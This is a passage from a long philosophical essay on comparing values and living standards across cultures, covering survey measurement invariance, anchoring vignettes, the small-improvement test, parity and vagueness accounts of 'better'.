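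A single international poverty line also has problems. The World Bank sets it at the median of the national lines in low-income countries, but The India Forum's *Oops! ... The World Bank Did it Again* notes that the standard deviation of those lines is more than half their average. It also cites a finding by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre that the cost of a comparable living standard varies considerably between EU countries, even after adjusting for prices. This supports Sen's claim that people with equal incomes can have unequal capabilities.

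### Measurement invariance

Incomes are measured in units, but when people answer survey questions about their health, freedom or values, they may use the same answers to mean different things. King, Murray and colleagues (2004) quote an example from Sen in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*. The Indian state of Kerala had the country's longest life expectancy but also its highest rate of reported illness. Bihar, which had very poor medical facilities, had one of the lowest rates, and Americans reported more illness than people in Kerala.

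Researchers test for this problem by asking whether a set of questions has measurement invariance, meaning that it works in the same way in every country. A simple model of one person's answer to one question is

*answer = τ + λη + error*.

Here η is the person's level of the attitude that the questions are meant to measure, λ is how strongly the answer responds to it, and τ is the answer to expect when η is zero. Researchers usually test for invariance in stages:

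- **Same structure.** The same questions go together in each country.
- **Same units.** Each question also has the same λ in each country, so researchers can compare differences in the attitude.
- **Same zero point.** Each question also has the same τ in each country, so researchers can compare national averages.

Suppose λ is 1 in two countries, but τ is 2 in the first and 4 in the second, because people in the second tend to agree with whatever an interviewer says. Ignoring error, someone in the first country with an η of 5 gives an answer of 7, and someone in the second with an η of 4 gives an answer of 8. The units match, but the answers put the two people in the wrong order.

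The best-known dispute concerns the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about their beliefs and priorities. Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel used its data to argue that people come to care more about self-expression and free choice as their societies grow richer and safer. Alemán and Woods tested the self-expression index for invariance and challenged its use in comparing countries. Rudnev (2016), in *Is measurement invariance just a nonsense?*, recalls that he and Hermann Dülmer had earlier tried a similar test, but the countries differed so much that the statistical models never reached a solution.

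Welzel and Inglehart (2015), in *Misconceptions of Measurement Equivalence*, rejected the test itself. They argued that an index should be judged by whether it is linked to other things in the way a theory predicts. They denied that its validity depends only on how well its questions go together, or that patterns among individuals matter more than patterns among countries. In their example, questions about emancipative values (roughly, support for free choice and equal opportunities) can fail to go together among individuals and still produce national averages that are strongly linked to other national characteristics.

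Such links are evidence that an index measures something, but they may not show what. If people in rich democracies were more likely to choose the top of a scale, whatever their values, an index could correlate with democracy without measuring anyone's values. Meuleman and colleagues reply in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research* (2022) that checking scores against outside facts presupposes that the scores are comparable.

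They were answering a later paper, *Non-invariance?*, in which Welzel and colleagues (2021) attributed much of the trouble to arithmetic. If nearly everyone in one country answers 1 when asked to rate from 1 to 10 whether divorce is ever justifiable, their answers vary too little to correlate much with their answers to other questions. The question can then fail the test even if people in that country understand it exactly as people elsewhere do. *Against the Mainstream* (Welzel, Kruse and Brunkert, 2023) offers a mathematical proof that differences between group averages on scales with fixed ends produce such failures.

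So a test can fail even when people understood the questions the same way, though the arithmetic doesn't prove that they did in any particular survey. A country where nearly everyone answers 1 probably approves of divorce less than one where most people answer 8. But the scale can't record disapproval stronger than 1, so it may understate the gap.

The two sides also disagree about what an index is. Answers should correlate if one underlying attitude causes them all, as a disease causes its symptoms, but they need not correlate if together they make up the thing measured, as income and education might make up social status. Welzel and colleagues understand values in the second way, and Meuleman and colleagues reply that they have not given enough theoretical justification for doing so. This second kind of index also needs weights for its parts, and changing the weights can change which country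 ranks higher.

Researchers can also use less rigid tests. Sokolov (2021), in *Measurement Invariance of Liberal and Authoritarian Notions of Democracy*, reviews two that suit surveys of very different countries. One allows τ and λ to differ slightly between countries, and the other looks for a solution in which most of the differences are small. These tests seem more reasonable than demanding exact equality across dozens of countries, but researchers must still judge how much difference is too much. Zhirkov and Welzel (2024), in *Rethinking Measurement Equivalence in Comparative Political Research*, observe that when the tests fail, a growing number of studies go beyond calling the survey unreliable and declare the cultural concepts themselves incomparable.

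### Anchoring vignettes

King and his co-authors proposed a way to measure differences in how people use a scale and then correct for them. Their method uses vignettes, short descriptions of imaginary people, as anchors. For a survey of how much political influence people have, it works like this:

1. Interviewers ask people how much say they have in getting the government to address issues that interest them, on a five-point scale from "no say at all" to "unlimited say".
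2. They describe several imaginary people who all lack clean drinking water. Alison backs an opposition candidate who has promised to act and seems likely to win. Jane's opposition party has made the same promise but is certain to lose. Moses cannot vote and suffers in silence.
3. They ask how much say each of these people has, using the same five answers.
4. Researchers replace each person's rating of their own influence with its position among that person's ratings of the vignettes. With three vignettes there are seven positions, from 1 for "below Moses" to 7 for "above Alison".

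A woman who says she has "a lot of say" scores 3 if she rates herself between Moses and Jane. Another who says she has only "some say" scores 5 if she rates herself between Jane and Alison, so the correction reverses their order.

If the answers came on a continuous scale, two vignettes would be enough to fix a zero and a unit:

*corrected score = (own rating − rating of Moses) / (rating of Alison − rating of Moses)*.

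This has the same form as the care-home score conversions. But a local mean may stand for different things in different countries, while Moses and Alison are in the same situation whoever rates them.

King and colleagues tried the method in 2002 on 430 people in two provinces of China and 551 in three provinces of Mexico. In the raw answers, Chinese respondents reported having more say in government than Mexican respondents did, although Mexicans had recently voted out their long-ruling party. The correction reversed the result. About 40 per cent of the Chinese respondents put themselves below Moses. Chinese respondents had been using "some say" or "a lot" to describe lower levels of influence than Mexican respondents had.

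The researchers had no independent measure of influence to check this against, but they did have one for eyesight. In surveys of China and Slovakia, people rated how well they could recognise someone across a road, and a random half also took an eye test. The test showed considerably worse eyesight in China. A standard analysis of people's own ratings found no significant difference, while the analysis with vignettes found one in the same direction as the test. This is good evidence that the method can work, though eyesight is much easier to define than political influence.

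The method relies on two assumptions. Response consistency means people use the answers in the same way for themselves as for the imaginary people. It would fail if people who felt inferior to Alison applied a higher standard to their own influence than to hers. Vignette equivalence means everyone sees the same level of influence in a given vignette, apart from random error. It would fail if some people understood "say" as voting and others as having useful personal connections. When the team asked people in sub-Saharan Africa about health, some judged a person who could run 20 kilometres less healthy than one who could run only five, because they thought anyone who wanted to run that far must be peculiar or mentally ill.

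Researchers can partly check the second assumption by seeing whether people rank the vignettes in the expected order, as they did on average in China and Mexico. But everyone could agree on the order and still disagree about how far apart Moses and Alison are.

### Incomparable scores and incomparable values

The raw answers from China and Slovakia gave a misleading comparison, but researchers could still compare eyesight in the two countries with an eye chart. Likewise, when a set of survey questions fails a test of invariance, researchers have reason to distrust comparisons based on the answers, but the failure doesn't show that the things they hoped to measure can't be compared. They may be able to write better questions, add vignettes or find a direct measure.

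A test might also fail because the concept being measured doesn't apply in one of the cultures, which would be closer to a problem with the values themselves. King and colleagues assume that what they are measuring exists and has a coherent meaning in each culture, and they accept that no procedure would help if it did not. "Has a say in government" might not apply to a society without any government, just as "tasty" doesn't apply to numbers. But a failed test can't show by itself that a concept doesn't apply, because a bad translation or a scale that is too short could produce the same result.

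Perfect measurement would not settle the matter either. A survey could show exactly how much people in each country value independence in old age, but they might value it too much or too little. Researchers could instead measure how much company and independence old people have, using the same units and zero points in every country. But old people might have more company in one country and more independence in the other, and no survey method could determine how much independence makes up for a given loss of company. One country's arrangements could still be better overall, since "better" requires only an ordering, not an exchange rate between company and independence.

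## Testing whether two options can be ranked

When neither of two options seems better, they may be equally good or they may have no ranking. A small change to one of the options sometimes distinguishes these cases, though measuring the options better does not.

Joseph Raz imagined a person who could have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist, with neither career seeming better than the other. If the legal career paid an extra $1,000 a year, it would be better than before, but it still wouldn't seem better than the musical one. If the two original careers had been equally good, even this small improvement would have made the legal career better than the musical one, so they were not equally good.

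The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the general form of this small-improvement test. Let A be the legal career, A+ the same career with the raise, and B the musical one, all judged with respect to one covering consideration V:

1. A is neither better nor worse than B.
2. A+ is better than A.
3. A+ is not better than B.
4. So A is not better than B, not worse than B, and not equally good.

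The argument assumes that anything better than one of two equally good things is also better than the other, which is a form of transitivity. If A and B were equally good, A+ would therefore be better than B, which contradicts the third premise. Length follows the same principle: if one of two equally long sticks grows by a millimetre, it becomes longer than the other. Someone could reject the principle for value and still call the careers equally good, but then it is hard to see what "equally good" would mean beyond "neither is better".

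A and B are therefore incommensurable, though they may or may not also be incomparable. If an improvement does make one option better than the other, that doesn't show whether the two were equally good before. For example, if the firm had offered another $500,000 a year, the legal career might have become better than the musical one even though the original pair had no ranking.

Decision theorists had the idea before moral philosophers, though they applied it to preferences. According to the encyclopedia, Leonard Savage hinted at it in 1954, and in 1958 R. Duncan Luce presented a version he credited to Howard Raiffa. Ronald de Sousa discussed it in 1974. Raz's version is about which career is better, and a person's preferences could be a poor guide to that. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong later used the same argument to compare the strength of moral requirements.

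### Doubts about the premises

A kitchen scale accurate only to 10 grams shows how the test might go wrong. Two bags of flour give the same reading. Adding 3 grams to one makes it heavier, but the readings still match. One bag may have been heavier all along, by too little for the scale to detect, so the matching readings don't show that the bags can't be ranked by weight.

Our judgement of careers may be just as coarse. Perhaps all we can reasonably say about the lawyer and the clarinettist is that we don't know which career is better. Donald Regan raised this kind of objection against Raz, and *The Possibility of Parity* (Chang 2002) calls it simple but powerful.

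Chang replies with a case in which ignorance seems unlikely. You taste a cup of coffee and a cup of jasmine tea, and neither tastes better to you. A slightly more fragrant jasmine tea would taste better than the first tea, but not better than the coffee. Since the question is only how the drinks taste to you, it is hard to believe that they have a ranking you don't know about. The philosopher Jeff McMahan objected that the taste of the first drink fades from memory before you try the second. Chang therefore offers another example, two dresses seen side by side.

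Even if this reply works for drinks and dresses, people have no such authority about which career is better or which policy is more just. For these cases, Chang imagines an appointments committee comparing the philosophical talent that two candidates, Aye and Bea, show in their writings. The members read everything, argue about it at length, collect opinions from around the world and conclude that neither candidate has shown more talent. She thinks they have positive evidence for this conclusion, and that anyone who says they are wrong has to explain why careful people make the same mistake so often. One possible explanation is that their judgement, like the kitchen scale, has a margin of error, and many candidates differ by less than that margin.

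Her more abstract argument doesn't depend on a verdict about any particular pair. Imagine a long row of legal careers that differ only in salary. Those at one end are worse than a given musical career, and those at the other end are better. Chang assumes that one extra dollar can't turn a career that is worse than the musical one into a career that is better. The argument then has two steps:

- Some legal career in the row must be neither better nor worse than the musical one. Otherwise the row would pass straight from worse to better, and a single dollar would make the difference.
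- That career can't be equally good either. If it were, adding 50 cents would make it better than the musical career and removing 50 cents would make it worse. Those two versions differ by only a dollar.

A defender of complete rankings has to reject the assumption about the dollar and accept that there is an exact salary at which the legal career becomes better than the musical one, even if nobody could ever find it. This is hard to believe, but people often find exact boundaries hard to believe when a word is vague. Chang later agreed that the small-improvement test alone is consistent with vagueness.

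### When the covering consideration shifts

The value V must be the same in all the premises. Stephen Schiffer and Richard Warner suggested to Chang that the extra $1,000 makes the lawyer's career better only as a legal career, whereas the other premises are about goodness as a career. Chang answers by using the narrower value, goodness as a legal career, in every premise. If neither a job in public interest law nor one in corporate law is better than the other as a legal career, adding $1,000 to the public interest salary still need not make that job the better legal career.

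A shift is easier to miss when the options come from different societies. Suppose an evaluator scores a pension scheme in one country and shared family households in another at 7 out of 10 for comfort. New heating raises the pension scheme's score to 8. She then visits the second country, where people care most about whether the old are honoured, and comes to agree with them that the improved scheme is no better than the households.

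Her notes don't make a valid test, because the improvement was in comfort and the last judgement was about honour. They seem to fit the test because neither arrangement was better, one of them improved, and the improved version still isn't better than the other. But in comfort, the two arrangements were equally good at first, and the pension scheme is now ahead by 8 to 7. The test would have been valid if she had used comfort throughout, or a broader consideration such as how well each arrangement cares for the old.

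The description of each option has to stay fixed too. A weekly visit from a paid nurse may be a clear improvement for an old woman living alone in a city where such visits are normal. It might make her life worse in a village where the neighbours would think her children had abandoned her. If the evaluator imagines the city when judging that the visits are an improvement, but the village when comparing living alone with the visits to living in a shared household, the evaluator has used two different options as A+.

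### The chaining argument

If the test succeeds, the next question is whether the two options are comparable in some other way. Chang argues that some of them are. Her example is the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo, and Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, sets out the argument in numbered premises, which come to this:

1. Neither Mozart nor Michelangelo is more creative than the other, and they are not equally creative.
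2. Mozart is comparable with Talentlessi, an imaginary and very bad sculptor, because Mozart is far more creative.
3. A chain of possible sculptors leads from Talentlessi up to Michelangelo, and each differs from the next by a small change in a single respect.
4. If Mozart is comparable with one sculptor in the chain, he is comparable with the sculptors on either side.
5. So Mozart is comparable with Michelangelo.

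Since none of the three standard relations holds between the two artists, Chang concludes that parity does.

The argument does not assume that comparability is transitive. With that assumption, the conclusion would follow at once, since both artists are comparable with Talentlessi, but the assumption is doubtful. The earlier code for the care of old people, which graded arrangements for company and independence, did not rank (5, 2) against (2, 5), although both are comparable with (1, 1), which is worse than either.

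The fourth premise fails under this code as well. If the grade for company in (2, 5) rises one point at a time, the option still can't be compared with (5, 2) at (3, 5) or (4, 5), but one more point, to (5, 5), makes it better. Chang discusses a similar rule for combining the well-being of two people, and she limits the premise to cases where people can balance one respect against another. So anyone who applies the chaining argument to the care of the old must first show that company and independence can be balanced in this way.

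Chang also considers whether a long series of small changes might introduce a new value. If a lawyer's salary rises step by step from $82,000 to $515,600, at some point the lawyer joins the very rich. The careers at the two ends then differ in more than pay, and comparability may not carry over from one to the other. She thinks the chain of sculptors avoids this problem, and she needs only one such chain for her argument.

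The most serious objection is that the argument is a sorites, a fallacy that reaches a false conclusion through many small steps that each seem plausible. For example, one could argue that someone with £1 is not rich, and that adding £1 never makes a person rich, so someone with £1 million is not rich. The second premise seems true only because "rich" has no exact boundary.

Chang saw this danger and argued that pairs like Mozart and Michelangelo are not borderline cases of "better" or "equally good". Elson replies that "comparable" could be vague instead. Talentlessi might be definitely comparable with Mozart, and Michelangelo definitely not, with a blurred boundary in between. Each step along the chain would then seem harmless for the same reason that adding £1 does. If the boundary is sharp, the fourth premise amounts to the claim that there is no such boundary, so anyone who believes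 in one has no reason to accept the premise.

Elson doesn't claim to show that the chaining argument's conclusion is false. Millionaires are obviously rich, so we know that the argument about the £1 million has gone wrong, but it isn't obvious that Mozart and Michelangelo are incomparable. His objection still removes most of the chaining argument's force against people who doubt that parity exists. It doesn't affect the small-improvement test, which doesn't use the fourth premise.

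### Refusing to compare

Some people will not weigh certain goods against each other. Raz asks us to imagine offering someone a large sum of money to leave their spouse for a month. Most people would refuse indignantly. Raz thinks this response is part of what companionship is, and that believing companionship and money are incommensurable is "itself a qualification for having certain relations".

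People do accept well-paid jobs that take them away from those they love. Raz argues that work is one part of a life and competes legitimately with the other parts, whereas taking money simply for not seeing someone has a different symbolic meaning and shows a lack of loyalty.

Chang (2001), in *Against Constitutive Incommensurability or Buying and Selling Friends*, reads Raz as arguing by elimination. Suppose a billionaire offers her a million dollars to end her friendship with Eve. If she believed the friendship was worth less than the money or exactly as much, her refusal could hardly express a high regard for it. If she believed it was worth more, she ought to be willing to buy such a friendship, but people don't want to buy friends. That leaves only the belief that friendship and money can't be ranked.

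Chang thinks this conclusion makes friendship depend on the wrong thing. Believing that Eve's friendship is worth more than a dollar surely doesn't disqualify anyone from being her friend. She also points out that if friendship is incomparable with money, money is equally incomparable with friendship, so believing this does not honour either of them. When people call a friendship "beyond compare", they usually mean it is vastly better.

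A ranking can explain the refusals too. Someone might care most about not exchanging friendship for money in either direction, next about having friends, and last about having money. This person would turn down the billionaire and would also decline to buy a friend. Raz accepts that such a ranking fits people's choices but denies that it describes how they value things. He says most of us don't think that people who give up companionship for money are acting against reason. Chang replies that sometimes they are, as when a person who has the necessities of life but no friends chooses luxuries over friends that would be just as easy to get.

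Chang (1997) questions the special status of cash offers with an example in her thesis, *Incomparability and Practical Reason*. She imagines being offered a million dollars for a dull job chopping down weeds in the Australian outback. Taking it would certainly end her close friendship with Eve. Few people would object if she weighed the job against the friendship, although the exchange is nearly the same as the one the billionaire offers. She concludes that friendship doesn't forbid the comparison, though it may well forbid the trade. She also argues that even if a friend had a duty to refuse the comparison, it could still have an answer, just as evidence that a juror has a duty to ignore can still be reliable.

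Her most far-reaching objection is that Raz makes incommensurability depend on which social institutions a person has joined. Raz says that people who value money above friends make no mistake and are just incapable of having friends. Friendship and money could then be incomparable for one person and comparable for another, and there would be no neutral way to say who is right. The comparison would again depend on the hidden fourth place in *Better(A, B; V; C)*, which here is membership of an institution.

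Raz has a partial answer. A man who would sell his friends has no real friendships to sell, so he and a loyal friend are not ranking the same two things differently. But this covers only the man's own relationships. He can still ask whether Chang's friendship with Eve is worth more than a million dollars, and on Raz's account his answer may differ from Chang's without either of them being wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy leaves open how serious this problem is, but it is serious for anyone who hoped to use Raz's example to show that two goods are unranked under a standard that holds for everyone.

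Elizabeth Anderson reaches a similar conclusion without relying on social conventions. She holds that a thing is good if it is rational to value it, and that people rationally value different things in different ways, such as with love, respect or awe. A comparison that serves no practical purpose is neither true nor false. She describes three situations in which there may be no good reason to compare the overall value of two goods:

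- **The comparison is pointless.** Ranking every work of art by its intrinsic merit would be a foolish and boring project.
- **A whim is good enough.** Someone deciding how to spend a free Sunday afternoon can follow a mood.
- **The goods have different roles in deliberation.** A woman who can save her dying mother only by giving up a friendship should ask what she owes to each of them, not which is worth more.

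Chang answers that a purpose for comparing two options can nearly always arise. The judge of a youth art contest may have to compare doggerel with subway graffiti, and a charity may have to choose between funding a Bach concerto and a Picasso exhibition. Someone free to pick a dessert on a whim may still have a good reason to compare them for nutrition. As for the mother and the friend, Chang thinks Anderson assumes that comparing two goods means placing them on a common scale and maximizing the total. A comparison requires neither. One friendship can be better than another in every respect even though there is no unit for measuring friendship.

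The reply about desserts is weaker than the others because it changes the covering consideration from overall value, which is what Anderson is talking about, to nutrition. But her argument also proves less than it seems to. If a comparison without a purpose is neither true nor false, then it is not false that one of the goods is better. The encyclopedia therefore suggests that she has described indeterminacy rather than incommensurability.

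Chang offers another way to understand people who call friendship a "higher" good than money. Her friendship with Eve is "emphatically" better than a million dollars if it is better and adding any amount of money wouldn't change that. This needn't hold for every friendship, since she would rather have a million dollars' worth of luxuries than her slightly awkward friendship with the local butcher. On this account, someone who angrily refuses the billionaire's offer may still have a definite ranking of the two options.

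### Experiments on trade-offs and incomplete preferences

The psychologist Philip Tetlock and colleagues studied this kind of anger in *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (2000). They call an exchange of a sacred value for a secular one, such as a life for money, a taboo trade-off. In one experiment, some participants read about a hospital administrator who could spend $1 million on a liver transplant for a five-year-old boy or on other hospital needs. Others read about a tragic choice between two equally sick boys when only one liver was available. The researchers varied which option the administrator chose and whether he decided quickly or after long thought.

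Participants thought better of him if he took his time over the tragic choice, but worse of him if he hesitated over the taboo one, even when he finally saved Johnny. They approved most when he saved Johnny without hesitation.

These reactions are poor evidence of incommensurability. People who thought a child's life and $1 million could not be ranked should not have minded so much which one the administrator chose. The participants' approval suggests that they ranked the child first and thought a decent person would see this immediately. This fits Chang's emphatic ranking better than Raz's account. The experiment does distinguish a refusal to compare from indifference, because indifferent people would not have been outraged. It can't show whether the participants' ranking was correct.

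Ricardo Guzmán and colleagues (PNAS, 2022) tested whether people's moral trade-offs are consistent. Participants read about a war that one country was certain to win. The country could keep fighting with conventional weapons, at the cost of many soldiers' lives, or bomb civilians to force an earlier surrender. In one version, 6 million soldiers would die without bombing, and almost none would die if the bombing killed 4 million civilians. Participants could also choose a compromise, in which about six fewer soldiers died for every four civilians killed. The researchers varied this ratio and checked whether each person's answers could all come from a single ordering of the outcomes.

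Many people chose compromises, and their answers responded to the rate of exchange and largely passed the consistency test. This counts against the idea that people are helpless when moral values conflict. But a person can be consistent without believing that the correct ranking covers every pair of options. Suppose there are several acceptable ways to weigh soldiers' lives against civilians' lives. Two people who each stuck to a different one would both pass, even if their answers were quite different. Because participants had to choose every time, the task could not distinguish people who were following a real ranking from people who consistently chose between options that have no ranking.

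In *Revealed Incomplete Preferences* (2022), Kirby Nielsen and Luca Rigotti asked people to rank gambles for money but let them leave options unranked. They used the rankings to estimate each person's preferences and decide the payments, which gave participants a reason to answer honestly. About 40 per cent left at least one pair unranked, though they rarely did so. Participants' choices showed more inconsistencies and reversals when they were forced to choose. Up to 98 per cent of participants showed indirect signs of incomplete preferences.

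The design also helps to rule out uncertainty about the odds as the reason people fail to rank two gambles. Incompleteness was about as common among people with precise beliefs about the odds as among people with imprecise ones, and it was similar when the odds were known. The researchers conclude that it comes more from imprecise tastes than from imprecise beliefs. However, a participant could still have had a definite preference and been unsure what it was.

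Adding a small sum of money to one gamble in each unranked pair would help distinguish incomplete preferences from indifference, since an indifferent person should then choose the improved gamble. But the result would show only what people prefer, not which option is better. A young musician may have no preference between a career in law and one as a clarinetist, even though one of them would be much better for her.

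## What a failure to rank two options shows

Suppose an old woman can live alone on a pension, with paid help, or move in with her children. We can judge which arrangement would care for her better by reusing the earlier grades. Living alone gets 2 for company and 5 for independence, and living with her children gets 5 and 2. A volunteer's weekly visit would raise the grade for company to 3 if she lived alone. Suppose also that a gain in company or independence can make up for a loss in the other, and that there are three acceptable ways of weighting the two. The table gives the weighted averages.

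| Weight on company | Living alone | Living alone, with visits | Living with her children |
|---|---|---|---|
| **30%** | 4.1 | 4.4 | 2.9 |
| **55%** | 3.35 | 3.9 | 3.65 |
| **70%** | 2.9 | 3.6 | 4.1 |

Someone who accepts all three weightings will hesitate to call either original arrangement better. The visits improve living alone on every weighting, but the children's home is still better when company gets 70 per cent of the weight, so they will still hesitate. The pair therefore seems to pass the small-improvement test. Philosophers' explanations of this differ mainly over whether one of the weightings is correct.

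### A ranking that nobody knows

Perhaps one weighting is correct and we don't know which. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Forrester for the view that things can look incommensurable only because we know too little about them, and that the missing knowledge may be impossible to get. Here the missing knowledge would be how much company matters compared with independence. More facts about the woman's life would not help, since we already have the grades.

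Epistemicism, a general theory of vague words, makes this easier to believe. Epistemicists hold that "bald" has an exact boundary, so losing one particular hair makes a man bald, although nobody can know which hair. Anyone who accepts this about baldness could also accept that there is an exact exchange rate between company and independence that nobody can discover.

But it is hard to see what would make 55 per cent the correct weight and 56 per cent a mistake. An epistemicist can say that the way people use "bald" somehow fixes its boundary. If the same were true of "better", the correct weight would depend on how people use the word, which seems to have little to do with how well anyone is cared for.

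In *Value Incommensurability*, Andersson and Herlitz (2022) deny that the problem is lack of knowledge, because people can study the options and consult experts and still not know whether, for example, hearing matters more than speech. But an epistemicist expects such inquiries to fail, so their failure is only weak evidence against epistemicism. Agreement would be better evidence for it. If people in different societies kept moving towards the same weighting as they learned more about old age, we would have some reason to think they were discovering the correct one.

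### A ranking that is indeterminate

John Broome, in a chapter of Andersson and Herlitz's collection, argues that there is nothing to discover because "better" is vague. He treats a vague word as a set of precise meanings, which he calls sharpenings. A sentence is definitely true if it is true on every sharpening. Suppose each weighting in the table is a sharpening of "better care". Then it is not definitely true that living alone is better, or that living with her children is. But one or the other is better on every weighting, so it is definitely true that one of them is better.

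Broome calls this soft incommensurateness. If two options were hard incommensurate, it would be definitely true that neither is better and that they are not equally good. The small-improvement test appears to show hard incommensurateness.

Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2022), in *The case for comparability*, explain why the appearance might be misleading. People say of a man with thinning hair that he isn't bald but isn't *not* bald either. They mean that he is neither definitely bald nor definitely not bald, so they aren't contradicting themselves. "Neither arrangement is better" may likewise mean only that neither is definitely better. In the table, "living alone isn't better" is true on two weightings and "living with her children isn't better" is true on one, but no weighting makes both true.

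Broome once thought he could show that vagueness leaves no room for hard incommensurateness. He relied on what he called the collapsing principle. Applied to "better", it says: if X is definitely not better than Y, but Y is not definitely not better than X, then Y is definitely better than X. The thought behind it is that Y has the stronger claim to be better, and that this should be enough. The argument runs as follows:

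1. Line up versions of living alone, from one with almost no company to one with plenty. The versions at one end are definitely worse than living with her children, and those at the other end are definitely better.
2. "Better than living with her children" is vague, so some versions are borderline cases of it.
3. Suppose that just below these borderline versions lies a zone of hard incommensurateness.
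4. Living with her children is definitely not better than any version in that zone. The borderline versions are better still, so it is definitely not better than them either.
5. A borderline version is not definitely *not* better than living with her children. By the collapsing principle, it is definitely better.
6. But then it was not a borderline version. So the zone supposed in step 3 does not exist.

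Luke Elson found a counterexample that Broome now accepts. Elson prefers to take holidays in large countries, but has no preference between two large countries or between two that aren't large. China is definitely large, Ireland definitely isn't, and France is a borderline case. Ireland is definitely not a better destination than France, but it isn't definite that France is no better than Ireland, so the principle implies that France is definitely better. That would require France to be definitely large, yet the same reasoning about France and China implies that France is definitely not large.

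Broome points out that this is a highly contrived kind of goodness, and thinks the principle may hold in common cases. But Dorr and colleagues give a counterexample about ordinary weight. A sculptor is soldering a bronze crown onto a statue, and it is not yet definite whether the crown is part of the statue. The principle implies that the statue is heavier than the original bronze but lighter than the original bronze and the crown together. Both could be true only if part of the crown belonged to the statue and the rest did not, which is certainly false. Broome might answer that the vague word here is "statue", not "heavier", but his principle was supposed to hold for comparisons in general.

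A weaker version concludes only that Y is definitely at least as good as X. It avoids both counterexamples and would still rule out hard incommensurateness, but Broome himself finds no independent appeal in it. It also comes close to assuming what it is meant to prove, because someone who believes in hard incommensurateness thinks a borderline option might be better than X, equally good, or incommensurable with it.

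Elson and Henrik Andersson give a less technical argument that appeals to simplicity. Everyone already accepts that evaluative words are vague. If vagueness explains why people can't rank the woman's two arrangements, there is no need to believe in gaps between values or in extra relations such as parity.

The argument works only if vagueness explains such cases, which Ruth Chang denies in the same collection. If it is vague whether the actor Jason Statham is bald, we can stipulate that he is, and nothing remains to be settled. But if we stipulate that a career in investment banking is better than one in interior design, the question of which is better remains open. Chang calls what is left over a "resolutional remainder".

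Dorr and colleagues reply to her earlier arguments with an example about the word "good". Imagine a series of careers that alternates between two professions and runs from bad to excellent, with neighbours that are always hard to rank. The first career isn't good and the last one is, yet at no point does one career seem good and its neighbour not good. This is typical of vagueness. But we can't settle by stipulation where the good careers begin any more easily than we can settle which of two neighbours is better. The reply seems only partly right to me. It shows that a vague question can stay open after a stipulation, but not that every hard comparison is vague.

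The vagueness view would gain support from evidence that people lose interest in such disputes once they learn they have been using "better" in slightly different senses.

### The logic of "better"

Some philosophers think that "better" leaves no gaps at all. According to Dorr and colleagues, Donald Regan argued for this from the requirements of practical reason, though only for the sense of "good" that the philosopher G. E. Moore used. They themselves defend a principle about every comparative, from "taller" to "funnier":

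*If both x and y can be assessed for how F they are, then one is more F than the other or they are equally F.*

The opening condition excludes noncomparable pairs. For example, the principle doesn't require the square root of two to be taller or shorter than the Eiffel Tower, because a number has no height.

Their evidence is that people infer without hesitation that if Taylor's paper isn't as good as Kyle's, then Kyle's is better. If the two papers were incommensurable, the premise would be true and the conclusion false, so the inference would be a mistake. People don't reason this way about every relation. For example, nobody infers from "my carburettor is not part of your computer" that your computer is part of my carburettor.

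Another argument starts from Strong Monotonicity, the principle that anything good is better than anything that isn't good. Suppose we improve living alone in tiny steps until it becomes a good arrangement. At some step, the old version A is not good and the new version A+ is. Living with her children can't be incommensurable with both, because if it is good, it is better than A, and if it isn't good, A+ is better than it. A believer in incommensurability could say that incommensurable options are always either both good or both not good. But the same reasoning applies to "very good" and "extremely good", and each further category would leave less room for incommensurability.

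*In defense of value incomparability* (Carlson and Risberg, 2025) replies to the arguments that rely on Strong Monotonicity. One way to resist the principle is to count an arrangement as good only if it reaches a certain level on every acceptable weighting. An arrangement that is outstanding on two weightings and falls just short on the third would then not be good, but it need not be worse than one that barely reaches the level on all three. The drawback is that people who infer "better" from "good" and "not good" would sometimes be wrong, and Dorr and colleagues would want to know why the mistake is so natural.

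They also use the context-sensitivity of evaluative words to explain the small-improvement test. Context here means the conversation in which someone uses a word, not the society or circumstances being judged. A committee chair may say that two candidates have equally good CVs. It would be silly to object that, if so, teaching one more class would have given one of them the better CV, because "equally good" covers a broad band in that conversation. The band narrows once people attend to small differences.

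The test may rely on this change. "Neither arrangement is better" and "living alone with visits is no better than living with her children" are both true while the bands are broad, but "the visits make living alone better" is true only once the bands are narrow. If so, the premises are not all true in any single conversation.

We could test this explanation by drawing people's attention to small differences from the start. If they still refused to rank the original pair, a change of bands could not fully explain their refusal. Dorr and colleagues would then appeal to vagueness, since they think one of the ordinary relations holds even when it is indefinite which one.

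Hájek and Rabinowicz (2021), in *Degrees of commensurability and the repugnant conclusion*, respond by imagining a society in which social standing depends only on descent. Ancestors stand higher than their descendants, and two people have equal standing only if they have the same ancestors. Members of unrelated families then can't be ranked against each other, and nothing about this is vague. The example shows that a language could have a comparative that leaves some pairs unranked, although it doesn't show that "better" is one.

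But the logic of the word "better" may matter less than it seems. We can define a relation, "better on every acceptable weighting", that leaves some pairs of options unranked whatever "better" means. The woman's family might reasonably care more about that relation, because they can use it to see when they can rank the arrangements without first deciding how much company matters.

### Rough equality and parity

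Derek Parfit described a literary prize whose candidates pass the small-improvement test. A novelist is neither better nor worse than one poet, and need not be worse than a second poet who is slightly better than the first. Parfit and James Griffin called pairs like the novelist and the first poet roughly equal. Parfit later wrote of imprecise equality, and denied that the imprecision came from vague concepts or ignorance. In his view, someone who knew all the facts would know that the comparison was imprecise.

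Chang's parity is meant to be a different relation. Equally good things do not differ in value, and when one thing is better, the difference favours it. When two things are on a par, Chang says, they differ in value but the difference favours neither. Rough equality can instead be understood as a blurred form of ordinary equality, which leaves only three basic relations. Chang takes "roughly equal" to mean that one thing is better, but by no exact amount. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Parfit's notion as too elusive to say definitely how it differs from hers.

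Both views explain why people can keep reasoning about pairs they can't rank, as Parfit did about Haydn and Tolstoy. In her doctoral thesis, Chang went further and argued that no two bearers of value are ever incomparable. But her chaining argument for parity is weak if "comparable" is vague, as Elson suggested.

Showing that a large improvement can break the deadlock is not enough either. If frequent visits raised the grade for company to 4, living alone would be better than living with her children on all three weightings, whether the original arrangements had been on a par or incomparable. To support parity, Chang needs a consequence of two things being on a par that would not follow if no positive relation held between them. Erik Carlson has also proposed a definition of parity in terms of the three standard relations. If his definition works, parity is a pattern of those relations rather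 than a fourth relation.

### No positive relation

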